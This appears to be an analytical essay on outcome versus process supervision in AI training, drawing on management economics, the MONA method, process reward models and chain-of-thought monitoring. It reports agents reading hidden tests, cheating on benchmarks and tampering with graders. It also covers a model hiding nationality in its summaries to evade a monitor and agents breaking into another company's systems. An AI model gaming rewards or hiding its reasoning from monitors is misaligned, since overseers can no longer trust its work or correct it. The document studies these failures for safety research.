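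The improvement was probably partly real. In a 2004–05 survey, 77% of emergency patients said they had spent less than four hours in the department. That was below the official figure of 96%, but up from 69% in the survey two years earlier. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the gain was genuine, because no one systematically audited the data. They found evidence of gaming by between 7% and 33% of organizations, depending on the study, but most of it was discovered by chance.

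### How often coding agents take shortcuts

Software tests are used to judge coding agents roughly as waiting-time targets were used to judge hospitals. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, took 89 programming and command-line tasks and gave each a folder containing its solution and grading tests. A monitor recorded whether an agent opened the files. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent opened them with no warning, with a general warning to avoid unintended solutions, and with an instruction not to read the folder.

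| Agent's model | No warning | General warning | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The warning in the middle column is the most realistic, because a developer can ask for honest work but can't name a loophole that nobody has found. With this warning, half of the first violations came in the first quarter of a run, so agents weren't using the files only as a last resort.

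Not every case in the first column was dishonest. The note described the folder's contents but didn't forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. However, the monitor would miss any shortcut that Roth and colleagues hadn't planted.

How often models hack tasks depends heavily on the benchmark. Four of these models hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, so an honest solution can't pass. The same four hacked at most 2% of the tasks in another benchmark, EvilGenie. *CheatBench* (Phan et al., September 2026) tested nine agents on ten kinds of work. Average cheating scores ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. In software engineering, cheating meant looking for the existing fix instead of writing one, and a task counted as cheated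 if the agent did this in any recorded attempt. Rates there ranged from 0% for three agents to 68% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

How often a model cheats also depends on the software around it. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of cases with its own company's software and in 97% with a general-purpose alternative, so a single cheating rate for "AI agents" would mean little.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) looked for gaming without planting anything. They gave agents a specification and visible tests of separate features, then ran hidden tests that combined those features as a real user would. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Zhao and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of reward hacking, but some of it may reflect a lack of skill, since combining features is harder than building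 each one. That would also explain the larger gap for smaller models.

### Whether the reward is to blame

These benchmarks record how agents behave after training, but they don't show that outcome rewards caused the behavior. Showing that requires an experiment that varies the training.

In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa, Khan and colleagues built a setting in which a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or alter the program that checks its answer, so they could compare the model's score with whether it had solved the puzzle. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated solutions written by another model. If as little as 1% of these contained hacks, the model learned to hack, and reinforcement learning then strengthened this behavior and spread it to other kinds of task. This fits Rad and colleagues' comparison of training to natural selection.

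A more serious worry is that a model that learns to game its rewards will also misbehave in ways that nobody rewarded. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and a November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic drew attention to it. Phan and colleagues cite a later Anthropic experiment in which training on deliberately vulnerable tasks produced agents that, in simulation, attacked other organizations' systems to get higher rewards.

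*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether learning to reward hack would cause less emergent misalignment if the model didn't regard hacking as wrong. The model first trained on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. It then trained on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by stopping the program before any test ran or by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. A version without these loopholes served as the control. The documents did not protect the model against emergent misalignment.

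*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that training in good values first didn't prevent the hacking itself. Researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, to have a particular character, then rewarded it on coding tasks that it could hack. The result counts against the AI version of clan control, at least in a small model whose later rewards contradict its earlier training.

The evidence is weaker for the real incidents of 2026. In what became known as the Hugging Face incident, agents that OpenAI was evaluating with reduced safeguards compromised research infrastructure and then broke into a separate company. According to Phan and colleagues, OpenAI identified reward gaming as a contributing factor. Outcome rewards are therefore a plausible cause of the break-in, but showing that they caused it would require a comparison with similar agents trained on different rewards.

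A case from Anthropic is more closely linked to training. The company rolled back a training run after agents learned to address reviewers whom their instructions never mentioned and to add excessive disclaimers to satisfy a reward for honesty. But a reward for honesty may well score what the model writes while it works, so the case is better evidence about gaming in general than about outcome rewards.

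### Can better measures solve the problem?

One reply is that all these rewards were badly designed, and that developers should fix the measure rather than stop rewarding results. Baker's model partly supports this. The next table leaves the programmer's real work unchanged and varies only how much a unit of tampering adds to the measure.

| Gain from a unit of tampering | Best rate | Surplus at the best rate | Surplus at a rate of 1 |
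|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Cutting the gain from 2 to 0.5 quadruples the surplus, and the measure doesn't have to be perfect to be worth rewarding strongly.

The calculation assumes that the designer knows every way to raise the measure. Suppose the designer cuts the gain from tampering to 0.5 and raises the rate to 0.8, but overlooks another trick that adds 2 per unit. The programmer now does 0.8 units of real work, 0.4 of tampering and 1.6 of the new trick. The surplus is −0.88, which is the true value of 0.8 minus the cost of 1.68. If the rate had stayed at 0.2, the surplus would have been about 0.1. Improving a measure is therefore safe in itself, but raising the rate in response can lose more surplus than the improvement gained.

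*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) gives the reply some experimental support. It compared two responses to hacking during training. When a monitor penalized suspicious outputs, the model either learned to write deceptive explanations or lost reward for valid solutions that the monitor had wrongly flagged. When a second model repaired the faulty tests during training, the model being trained kept its coding ability and its reasoning continued to match its code. In Baker's terms, repairing the tests reduced the gain from tampering, while the penalty added another measure to game. The model being trained had only 4 billion weights and each task took a single turn, so the method has not yet been tested on agents that work for hours on live systems.

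Holmström and Milgrom suggest that when an employer can't measure performance well, it can restrict what else the employee may do. Developers can similarly keep the solutions and the grading program out of an agent's reach, which works without anyone having to detect a violation. Myopic training would instead stop crediting an early action for a later success.

Some outcomes will stay hard to measure, such as the value of a research project that won't be clear for twenty years. For outcomes that can be measured, Bevan and Hood recommend auditing the data, making unannounced visits, and leaving managers unsure of exactly what inspectors will check. Zhao and colleagues' hidden tests apply the same idea to code. These tests are informative only while they are kept out of the reward, and a developer who keeps whichever version of a model does best on them also starts to select for passing them.

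## Judging each action before its consequences are known

Audits and hidden tests make results harder to fake. A developer can also reward an action before it has any results, based on how good it looks at that point. If the action later influences the person who judges the system, that influence doesn't increase its reward, so training doesn't select for it. This is the main safety argument for process supervision, and it applies whether or not step labels produce more correct answers.

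### Why tampering stops paying

Ought argues that measures of long-term success can't fully separate things that seem good from things that are good. If the easiest way to raise the measure is to compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution, a capable enough system will eventually do so.

At the process end of Ought's spectrum, developers would instead train each part of a system on its own role. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, one part might search for studies, another might check whether each study was a randomized trial, and a third whether its participants resembled the person asking. Training would not reward any part for making the final answer popular. The approach also suits questions whose answers arrive too late for training, such as how a vaccine affects people over several decades.

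Ought concedes that developers will be strongly tempted to supervise outcomes instead. Training the whole system on a single measure can almost always improve its performance on that measure, but the separate parts gradually lose their meaning. Computer vision and language processing both began with more structured systems, and systems trained as a whole later outperformed them.

Uesato and colleagues make a narrower argument about tampering, which means corrupting the source of feedback to get better feedback. Their example is an assistant that repeatedly interacts with the same users. If training rewards total user satisfaction, the assistant may steer users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead evaluate each action separately, the assistant might still change their preferences, but the higher ratings that follow don't increase the reward for the action that caused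 the change.

A developer could instead penalize any manipulation they detect, but it is hard to tell whether a system has changed what its users like. Decisions that each look harmless can also have a large combined effect.

### How MONA assigns credit

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this argument into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds later rewards to an action's credit:

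ordinary credit = reward now + γ · (next reward) + γ² · (the one after) + …

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets the discount. MONA drops every term after the first and adds a judgment by an overseer, who may be a person or a model:

MONA credit = reward now + approval

The overseer rates its approval of each action by estimating how much the action improves future prospects, without seeing what it leads to. The training is myopic, or short-sighted, because actions are not credited with later rewards, so any foresight has to come from the overseer.

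Suppose an assistant chooses books for a reader in two steps. It first recommends a book or asks a question, which the reader rates out of 10. It then picks a box of books, which the reader rates out of 20. The assistant could start the reader on a formulaic series. This would leave the reader wanting more of the same, which is easy to supply, but the overseer doesn't think the series serves the reader well. The numbers are invented, and the discount factor γ is 1.

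| First action | Rating now | Rating of the box | Ordinary credit | Approval | MONA credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the reader's tastes | 3 | 10 | 13 | 10 | 13 |
| Recommend a good novel | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Start the formulaic series | 5 | 18 | 23 | 2 | 7 |

Ordinary training favors the series, because the 18 points are credited to the action that led to them. Training on the immediate rating alone favors the novel, so the assistant wouldn't learn to ask questions. MONA favors asking, because the overseer can see why it will help. The overseer only needs to see less value in the series than in the alternatives, and doesn't need to work out that the series makes the reader easier to please.

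Adding approval to ordinary training would not be enough, because the series would earn 5 + 2 + 18 = 25 and the question 3 + 10 + 10 = 23. Cutting off later credit provides the protection, and approval keeps the assistant useful without it.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove more generally that training gives a MONA agent an incentive to influence the immediate reward and the overseer's approval with each action, but not any later reward. The agent can therefore still gain by making the overseer overrate an action.

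### Three experiments and a follow-up

In the paper's main experiments, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether later rewards were also credited to earlier actions.

In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program that earned reward for passing them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model was writing trivial tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests not used in training. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. The setting is somewhat artificial because they had to tell the model to program badly, as it was otherwise too good at these problems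 to improve.

The second experiment used invented loan applications. A model summarized each application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The model earned 1 for choosing the rewarded decision and −1 otherwise, so if it used cash flow and ignored nationality, it could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

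The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the ordinary model scored well above that. A monitor looked for references to nationality, but it penalized each model by less than 0.002 out of 1 on average. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply and the MONA model's did not. The ordinary model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries.

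The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to have caused this concealment. *MONA Three Month Later* (2025) reports that the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality in one experiment and got almost the same results. They suspect that earlier safety training had already made the model reluctant to mention it.

The third experiment was a simple grid game in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. The agent could also interfere with the camera that ends the game, then collect the reward twice. Agents that planned further ahead did this more often. To check that MONA changes incentives and doesn't merely keep an agent from discovering the trick, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always interfered with the camera. MONA removed this behavior in about as many training steps as it took to teach the task from scratch.

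In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) confirmed the contrast in the project's released results for this game, then replaced the ideal overseer with a learned one.

| Training | Interfered with the camera | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The second row shows what MONA can do with an excellent overseer, since the approval came from a program that already played the game as intended. The third row is harder to interpret because Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original project, and ran most versions once. Heath also points out that an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat. Longer training might have produced more intended behavior or more interference.

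Heath's overseer combined two simple models, one predicting intended behavior and the other predicting interference with the camera, so it had information about the strategy it was supposed to prevent. MONA's main attraction is that it should work even when nobody recognizes the bad strategy, and this extension doesn't test that.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried an auction game in which two models could collude. The result was inconclusive because ordinary training never settled on collusion, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

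### Keeping results out of the approval

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and that decision's reward was used as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries so that the copy's decisions depended on nationality. Training was still myopic, but the approval for the first step now depended on the result of the later decision.

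Farquhar and colleagues rank several sources of approval by safety. In one of the safest, overseers predict whether an action would help them finish the task themselves, but this rules out plans they couldn't carry out. In a less restrictive option, which the researchers expect will often be best, overseers predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task.

A prediction market is riskier because traders might notice nationality hidden in a loan summary, correctly predict a high reward, and never explain why. Simulating the agent's next steps is even riskier. If the overseer waits for the real result, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. In the book example, the approval for the series would then be 18 and its total would return to 23.

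Past results can reintroduce the same pressure, though more slowly. If readers of formulaic series rated them highly last year, an overseer who studies those ratings may start to approve of such series. Developers can't fully prevent this, because people learn judgment from experience. But a person can ask what produced the high ratings before approving more such series, a check that a reward model trained only on the ratings lacks.

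For the same reason, MONA differs from a PRM that predicts final success. Automatic step labels record how often a step leads to the right answer, so a step can score well even if it helps reach that answer in an unwanted way. *MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback* (Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, 2025) rules out step rewards that are "reverse-engineered from outcomes."

Labels from people who judge the step itself avoid this problem, unless training also adds up the step rewards. Two separate choices therefore matter:

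| | A step earns only its own score | A step also earns later scores |
|---|---|---|
| **The judge uses foresight** | MONA | Human step labels, with rewards added up |
| **The judge uses results** | Step scores that predict final success | Ordinary outcome training |

Uesato and colleagues' PRM training was close to MONA because it treated every step as a separate episode and used human labels. But their grade-school math problems gave the model little to tamper with, so the study couldn't show whether training this way made the model safer. Much chatbot training is also similar to MONA, since people rate individual replies and the model learns to get higher ratings.

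### What the method leaves unprotected

MONA doesn't prevent a system from earning an undeserved reward with a single action, such as a flattering reply. In the coding experiment, the model could still write a program that recognized each test instead of solving the problem, so the researchers penalized long programs to discourage this. They argue that a system has fewer ways to deceive its overseer and less power to do harm in a single step than in a series of steps. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough to evaluate, since a step that covered a week of work would lose most of the benefit.

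Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, asked Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, why the model didn't write easy tests anyway, since an easy test can be just as correct as a thorough one. Lindner answered that MONA creates no pressure toward easy tests, and that the model scoring the tests probably scored thorough ones somewhat higher. The researchers didn't try a version that scored only correctness. If good and bad first steps earn the same approval, the result depends on what the model already tends to do.

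Filan also raised AI researcher Richard Ngo's objection that an overseer can imagine the wrong future. Someone who approves the first paragraph of a book is partly imagining the finished book, and may not foresee that it will turn into propaganda. Myopic training would then reward the first step of a long plan that the overseer would reject. In the book example, if the overseer gave the series an approval of 9, it would score 14 points, enough to beat the question.

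Proponents reply that a bad plan has to look at least as good as the honest alternative when the overseer judges it. Lindner expects the first steps of most such plans to look strange. Training also doesn't reward the first step for the plan's eventual success, so it doesn't search for plans that work. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah admit that this is no guarantee, because the steps that look best to people could still have bad results.

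In the comments on their post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether MONA was the same as Karnofsky's version of process supervision, which Byrnes had analyzed a couple of years earlier. Shah confirmed that it was. In that version, the system reasons without access to the outside world, and auditors score only some of the steps it proposes.

Byrnes accepts that Karnofsky's method prevents one possible cause of disaster. Without it, a system might improperly gain a little money or influence, do its task better as a result, and earn a higher reward. Over many rounds, this could train it to seek power boldly and secretly. The method rewards only the thinking that produced a proposal, so it can't reinforce such actions in the world.

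Judging each action before its consequences are known doesn't prevent a second failure, in which a system behaves well throughout training but develops its own goals and later acts on them. When a system thinks at length before each proposal, training rewards it for planning, inventing strategies and predicting the auditor, and these skills would help it pursue those goals. If the system also cares about the future, as Byrnes expects, and then meets an opportunity unlike anything in training, correction may come too late.

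Karnofsky thinks this is noticeably less likely if training has never rewarded models for pursuing unintended results. The MONA researchers say their method doesn't address the problem directly but might help by giving models less reason to hide their reasoning.

### The cost in capability

Byrnes's stronger objection is that the method could make a system much less useful. If a system can propose a thousand similar acceptable steps and only one of them advances the project, the auditor has to identify that one, because the system is not rewarded for the project's success. The auditor might have to redo much of the project to know enough to do this.

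Decisions about what to find out are especially hard to audit. Suppose a system designing a laser sensor proposes to buy a copy of a safety standard for $225 because it is unsure of the rules. The auditor can't see whether the system is unsure. Training therefore favors purchases that look informative to the auditor, which may not resolve the system's doubts.

Judging actions this way would also discourage good ideas that nobody understands yet. In a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would be very unlikely to produce such a move, because people couldn't see its value in advance.

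They also prove that MONA need not limit a system to what an expert would do. Suppose the approval for an action equals the reward an expert could expect to collect by taking over afterward. A perfectly trained MONA agent then does at least as well as the expert, and better wherever it finds an action the expert would value more than their own choice. However, the proof assumes that the overseer can value every action accurately, which Byrnes doubts.

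Shah answers a similar worry by arguing that an overseer's mistakes needn't ruin a task. If an overseer carelessly approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table, the overseer can see what has happened at the next step and approve going back. The agent might be slow, but it could still book the table. Shah would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each click. This argument is more convincing for errors that show up quickly than for a poor choice early in a research project.

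The experiments used only two-step tasks and a small grid, so they don't establish how much performance MONA would lose. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on early 2025 systems because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking. That advice looks less safe now that agents under evaluation at OpenAI have broken into another company's systems.

Reviewing steps also takes human attention that developers might put to better use by specifying the outcome more precisely. Knowing exactly what result a system was trained to produce can make its failures easier to predict. Chip design suits this approach. Uesato and colleagues point out that a program can measure a layout's power consumption and area, while judging the design process would require detailed expert knowledge.

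Even with better measures, a designer may overlook some way of raising them, which is the problem in Baker's model, and there may be no usable measure of the effects a policy will have in thirty years. Overseers don't have to read everything. Karnofsky's auditors check only a sample of steps, and in MONA's coding and loan experiments a language model scored the first step. Scoring by a model saves human attention, but a system can then earn approval by fooling that model.

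## How rewarded steps are gamed

A supervisor who rewards steps is still relying on a measure, which is somebody's opinion of each step. An employee or a model can raise that opinion without working any better, most simply by doing what the supervisor expects to see. Economists have worked out when people have reason to do this, and a study of a Chinese phone factory illustrates the harm it can do.

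### Acting like an able person

In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) asks whether an employer can be worse off for seeing an expert's actions as well as their results. According to Holmström's informativeness principle, more information about an agent's actions never makes the best contract worse, provided the employer can settle in advance how pay will depend on what they see. Prat's expert has no such contract and wants only to look able, perhaps to keep the job.

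Suppose a fund manager has to choose between shares, which are right if the market rises, and cash, which is right if it falls. Rises and falls are equally likely, and half of all managers are able. An able manager's research always detects a coming rise, but before a fall it is no better than a coin toss. Other managers' research is always a coin toss. Neither the investor nor the manager knows which kind the manager is. (The probabilities come from Prat's example. The fund is an illustration.)

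If the investor sees only whether the choice was right, the manager does best by following the research, which is right five times in eight. After a success, the investor's belief that the manager is able rises from 1/2 to 3/5, and after a failure it drops to 1/3. (The paper prints 2/5 for a failure, but the two beliefs, weighted by how often each occurs, have to average 1/2.)

Now let the investor see the choice too. If managers follow their research, the investor will hold these beliefs about the chance that a manager is able:

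| | Market rises | Market falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager bought shares** | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| **Manager held cash** | 0 | 1/2 |

An able manager never misses a rise, so holding cash before one shows that a manager is not able. Buying shares is never worse for a manager's reputation and can be much better. Even when a manager's research predicts a fall, there is still a one-in-three chance of a rise, so the investor's belief that the manager is able will average 5/9 if the manager buys and 1/3 if the manager holds cash. The manager therefore ignores the research and buys. When every manager does this, the choice is right only half the time, and the investor can no longer tell who is able.

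Prat works out exactly when this happens. With rises and falls equally likely, and shares as the flattering choice, managers will follow their research only if

*D*(fall) / *D*(rise) ≥ *W* / *C*

*D* is how much more often an able manager's research is right than another manager's. *W* is the chance that a manager's research wrongly predicts a rise before a fall, and *C* is the chance that it correctly predicts a rise before a rise, both averaged over all managers. In the example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.5/0.75, or 0.67, so the condition fails. If able managers detected 75% of falls, both sides would be 0.5 and managers would follow their research again. The investor would then gain from seeing the choice, because it would help identify able managers without changing what they do. Seeing the choice hurts the investor when one choice is much better evidence of ability than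 the other.

The danger also depends on how often the investor sees results. A manager who buys against the evidence will probably fail, and only that risk discourages the manager from doing it. Prat shows that the less often an employer sees results, the less it should see of the actions. He infers that decisions should stay private until their effects are known, and points out that open-government codes in more than thirty countries allow some secrecy while officials are still deciding. This is a problem for process supervision, and especially for MONA, because supporters recommend judging steps mainly where results are slow or hard to measure.

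Prat cites a 1992 comparison that fits the theory, in which American pension funds did worse than mutual funds. Pension fund managers explain their strategies to professional monitors, while investors mostly choose mutual funds by their returns. The two kinds of fund also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Training could make a language model conform in a similar way, even though it has no career to protect, if the judge favors the steps that a good solver usually takes. Developers have an advantage over Prat's investor, who would like to promise not to look at the manager's choices but will be tempted to look once they are made. A developer can leave part of the record out of the reward calculation, and the training program will then compute the reward without it.

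### Phones made behind a curtain

Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied what was then the second-largest mobile phone factory in the world. Three students born in China took jobs on its assembly lines, and only three senior managers knew who they were. The students' coworkers soon taught them faster ways of working and told them to stop using these methods whenever a manager or customer came near.

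One job was to put bar-code stickers on metal covers, fit the covers to circuit boards and scan the codes. Under the official method, workers were supposed to apply the stickers and covers one at a time, put the boards on a rack, then take every board out again to scan it. Instead, they scanned the stickers while they were still on the roll. One of the students estimated that this made applying them at least four times faster. When managers watched, the workers went back to the official method, and the lines slowed down.

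The factory paid a flat rate for each shift, so the workers earned nothing extra for working faster. They hid their methods because explaining an improvement took more effort than it was worth and a manager might blame them for breaking the posted rules. Ouchi would probably have grouped this factory with his tin can plant, where managers know the steps, but the workers, who repeated their tasks 2,400 times a shift, had found better steps.

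Bernstein then hung curtains around two of sixteen production lines for five months. Each line had a day crew and a night crew, so four crews worked behind curtains and 28 did not. The curtained crews' average output rose from 216 to 240 working devices an hour, while the others' went from 219 to 218. Bernstein describes the gain as up to 10–15%, but his statistical estimates range from 14.5 to 24.9 devices an hour, or about 7% to 12%.

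Working harder because they knew they were being studied is unlikely to explain the workers' improvement, since output also rose among the night crews, who thought the curtains were for the day shift's benefit. Still, only two lines had curtains, and privacy from managers was only part of what changed. The workers credited about a third of the improvement to fixing temporary problems their own way, a third to trying out new ideas, and the rest to fewer interruptions and less time spent hiding things.

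The curtains hid the workers' steps, but computers still counted every line's output, and the company's analysts noticed the improvement in their monthly report. The experiment therefore resembles a move from behavior control to output control more than an end to supervision. It also depended on an output count that the workers couldn't easily change. On the whiteboards they filled in by hand, they tended to write the hourly target regardless of how much they had made.

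Employees game both kinds of control. In a 1996 survey of marketing employees, Sridhar Ramaswami linked heavier output control and heavier process control (his term for behavior control) to more dysfunctional behavior, such as gaming the performance measures. A survey like this can't establish which came first, since managers may tighten control over people who already misbehave.

### Steps that only sound right

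A process reward model (PRM) can make the same mistake as a manager who prefers the official method. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems, using the product of a PRM's step scores as the only reward. The scores rose quickly during training, but the share of right answers barely changed.

They then scored the solutions with a second PRM that was not used in training. The next table compares the result with that of their own method, which limits when the PRM's scores count. Both models got nearly all of these problems wrong.

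| Training method | Score from the PRM used in training | Score from the other PRM | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM scores alone | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

The first model had learned to write solutions that one particular judge scored highly. When asked about circles and squares drawn inside one another, it wrote a tidy solution with a heading for each step but got the wrong answer. Agrawal and colleagues also found that such solutions overused certain stock words. In Baker's terms, this phrasing raised the measure without adding to the true value.

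They treat the second PRM's higher score for VeriGate as a sign of better reasoning. That may be right, but the two models were equally bad at getting the answer, so the only evidence is that score, and the second PRM could also miss some kinds of bad reasoning.

### Letting the answer decide when steps count

One remedy is to count the step reward only when the final result is correct. *ReCode* (2025) describes a system that trains models to write programs this way. A reward model scores the reasoning behind each program, but the score counts only if the program works. Simply adding the reasoning score to the reward for a working program left the model free to inflate that score without writing better programs.

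In this hypothetical example, a model makes four attempts at writing a program. A working program earns 1, and the reward model scores the reasoning from 0 to 1.

| Attempt | Program works | Reasoning score | Simple sum | Reasoning counts only if the program works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reasoning | Yes | 0.90 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Muddled reasoning | Yes | 0.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Fluent but mistaken | No | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
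| Clumsy and mistaken | No | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

With the simple sum, the average score is 1.09. The fluent failure scores only 0.14 below that and the clumsy one 0.89 below, so training discourages the fluent failure much less. If all four attempts had failed, the fluent one would probably have scored above average, and training would have reinforced it. With the condition in the last column, both failures score 0.80 below that column's average, and fluency can raise the scores only of programs that work.

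A model could still learn to make the reasoning behind its working programs look better than it is, though this would do less damage. The model also learns nothing when every attempt fails, as with answer-only rewards.

VeriGate uses nearly the opposite rule. If some attempts are right and others wrong, it scores them only by their answers. If all of them are wrong, it uses the PRM's step scores instead, so the model can still learn something. The table gives the share of right answers on a set of grade-school problems and the average over six mathematics tests, including that set. The smaller model has 1.5 billion weights and the larger one 7 billion.

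| Reward | Smaller model, grade-school problems | Smaller model, average | Larger model, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71.1% | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| PRM scores only | 31.2% | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| PRM scores, but only if all attempts fail | 71.0% | 26.7% | not reported |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 27.8% | 43.6% |

Training on PRM scores alone badly damaged the smaller model and hardly affected the larger one. For the smaller model, using the PRM only on problems where none of the model's answers were right undid the damage. VeriGate's other changes, to how it spreads credit over the steps, added about one more point. In total, VeriGate raised the smaller model's average score three points above answer-only training. Agrawal and colleagues report this as an average improvement of about 20%, but that figure averages the percentage gains on the six tests, and an 84% gain on one of them accounts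 for most of it.

Their rule relies on the PRM for the hardest problems, where the PRM is least accurate. The PRM separated right solutions from wrong ones fairly well on a standard test but poorly on harder sets, where it gave many right solutions low scores. The rule would also apply often, because after one round of answer-only training, the smaller model still failed every attempt on 40% of the problems in the main training set.

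Agrawal and colleagues prove that some tricks wouldn't benefit the model. VeriGate gives each step the total of its own and all later scores, then compares these totals across the attempts at a problem. If a trick raises every total by the same amount, the comparison doesn't change, so the model gains nothing. But a new trick usually appears in one or two attempts first, and those attempts would still score higher than the others.

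Both remedies also need a reliable way to check the result. A developer who turned to step rewards because nobody could judge the result, as in Ouchi's research laboratory, can't use either.

### Reading private reasoning without grading it

*ReCode* rewards the model's reasoning rather than the program it submits. This raises another problem, because developers also read reasoning text to check whether a model is cheating. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalizing bad reasoning text can teach a model to hide its intent while still misbehaving.

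Losing a model's written reasoning as evidence would make the model harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes tests of monitorability, meaning how well a second model, the monitor, can predict what a model has done, for example whether it cheated or relied on a hint. In almost every test, monitors did substantially better with the reasoning than with only the model's actions and answers.

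OpenAI therefore recommends against applying strong training pressure to the reasoning. Developers can still grade the visible work, such as the code, the tool calls and the final answer. A monitor reads the reasoning, but its findings don't affect the reward. When it finds cheating, the developer can repair the task. For instance, during one training run a model found two tricks that worked in nearly all of its training tasks, and OpenAI's researchers fixed the bugs that allowed them. If users want to see the reasoning, a separate model can write a cleaned-up summary.

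Korbak, Carroll and Baker describe an ongoing commitment by OpenAI not to put such pressure directly on the reasoning of its leading models.

The factory Bernstein studied is a partial comparison. He argues that groups get privacy either by blocking the view or by disguising what they do, and that people without a barrier will turn to disguise. The phone workers posted lookouts and put on a show for visitors, and much of that stopped once they had a curtain. Ungraded reasoning is like a curtain that the developer can see through. A factory manager would find it hard to offer this, because workers who know they are being watched have to trust that nothing will come of it. A model doesn't need that trust, because training has no direct way to favor innocent-looking reasoning if the reasoning never affects the reward.

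### Grading it by accident

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had accidentally let the systems that score their models see the reasoning.

The largest error in which Anthropic accidentally trained against a model's chain of thought (CoT) affected about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the AI safety research organization Redwood Research's post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to a passage quoted in the comments on the post, it was confined to tasks that involved using graphical interfaces, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems.

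An earlier, separate error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples to scoring systems, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, apparently because it hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid this.

Redwood Research thinks that someone could have caught the 8% error by reading exactly what the scoring system received in 100 random cases. If 8% of cases are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones include none is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000. But the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. A better test is to alter the reasoning, leave everything else alone and see whether the score changes. Redwood estimates that a process that caught most such errors would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

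The same post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI later built a system to detect this kind of grading, ran it on past training and found that some of its graders had also seen the reasoning. These graders are language models that read a record of each attempt and score it. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader that saw the reasoning scored 1.5% of the training attempts.

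OpenAI let Redwood read a draft of its findings, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes the tests:

- OpenAI checked whether seeing the reasoning changed the graders' scores, and found no effect that was easy to measure.
- It tracked its monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant.
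- It repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, which showed no effect on monitorability. It did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- It ran separate experiments in which it graded reasoning on purpose. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and the properties of the reasoning that it examined did not change substantially.

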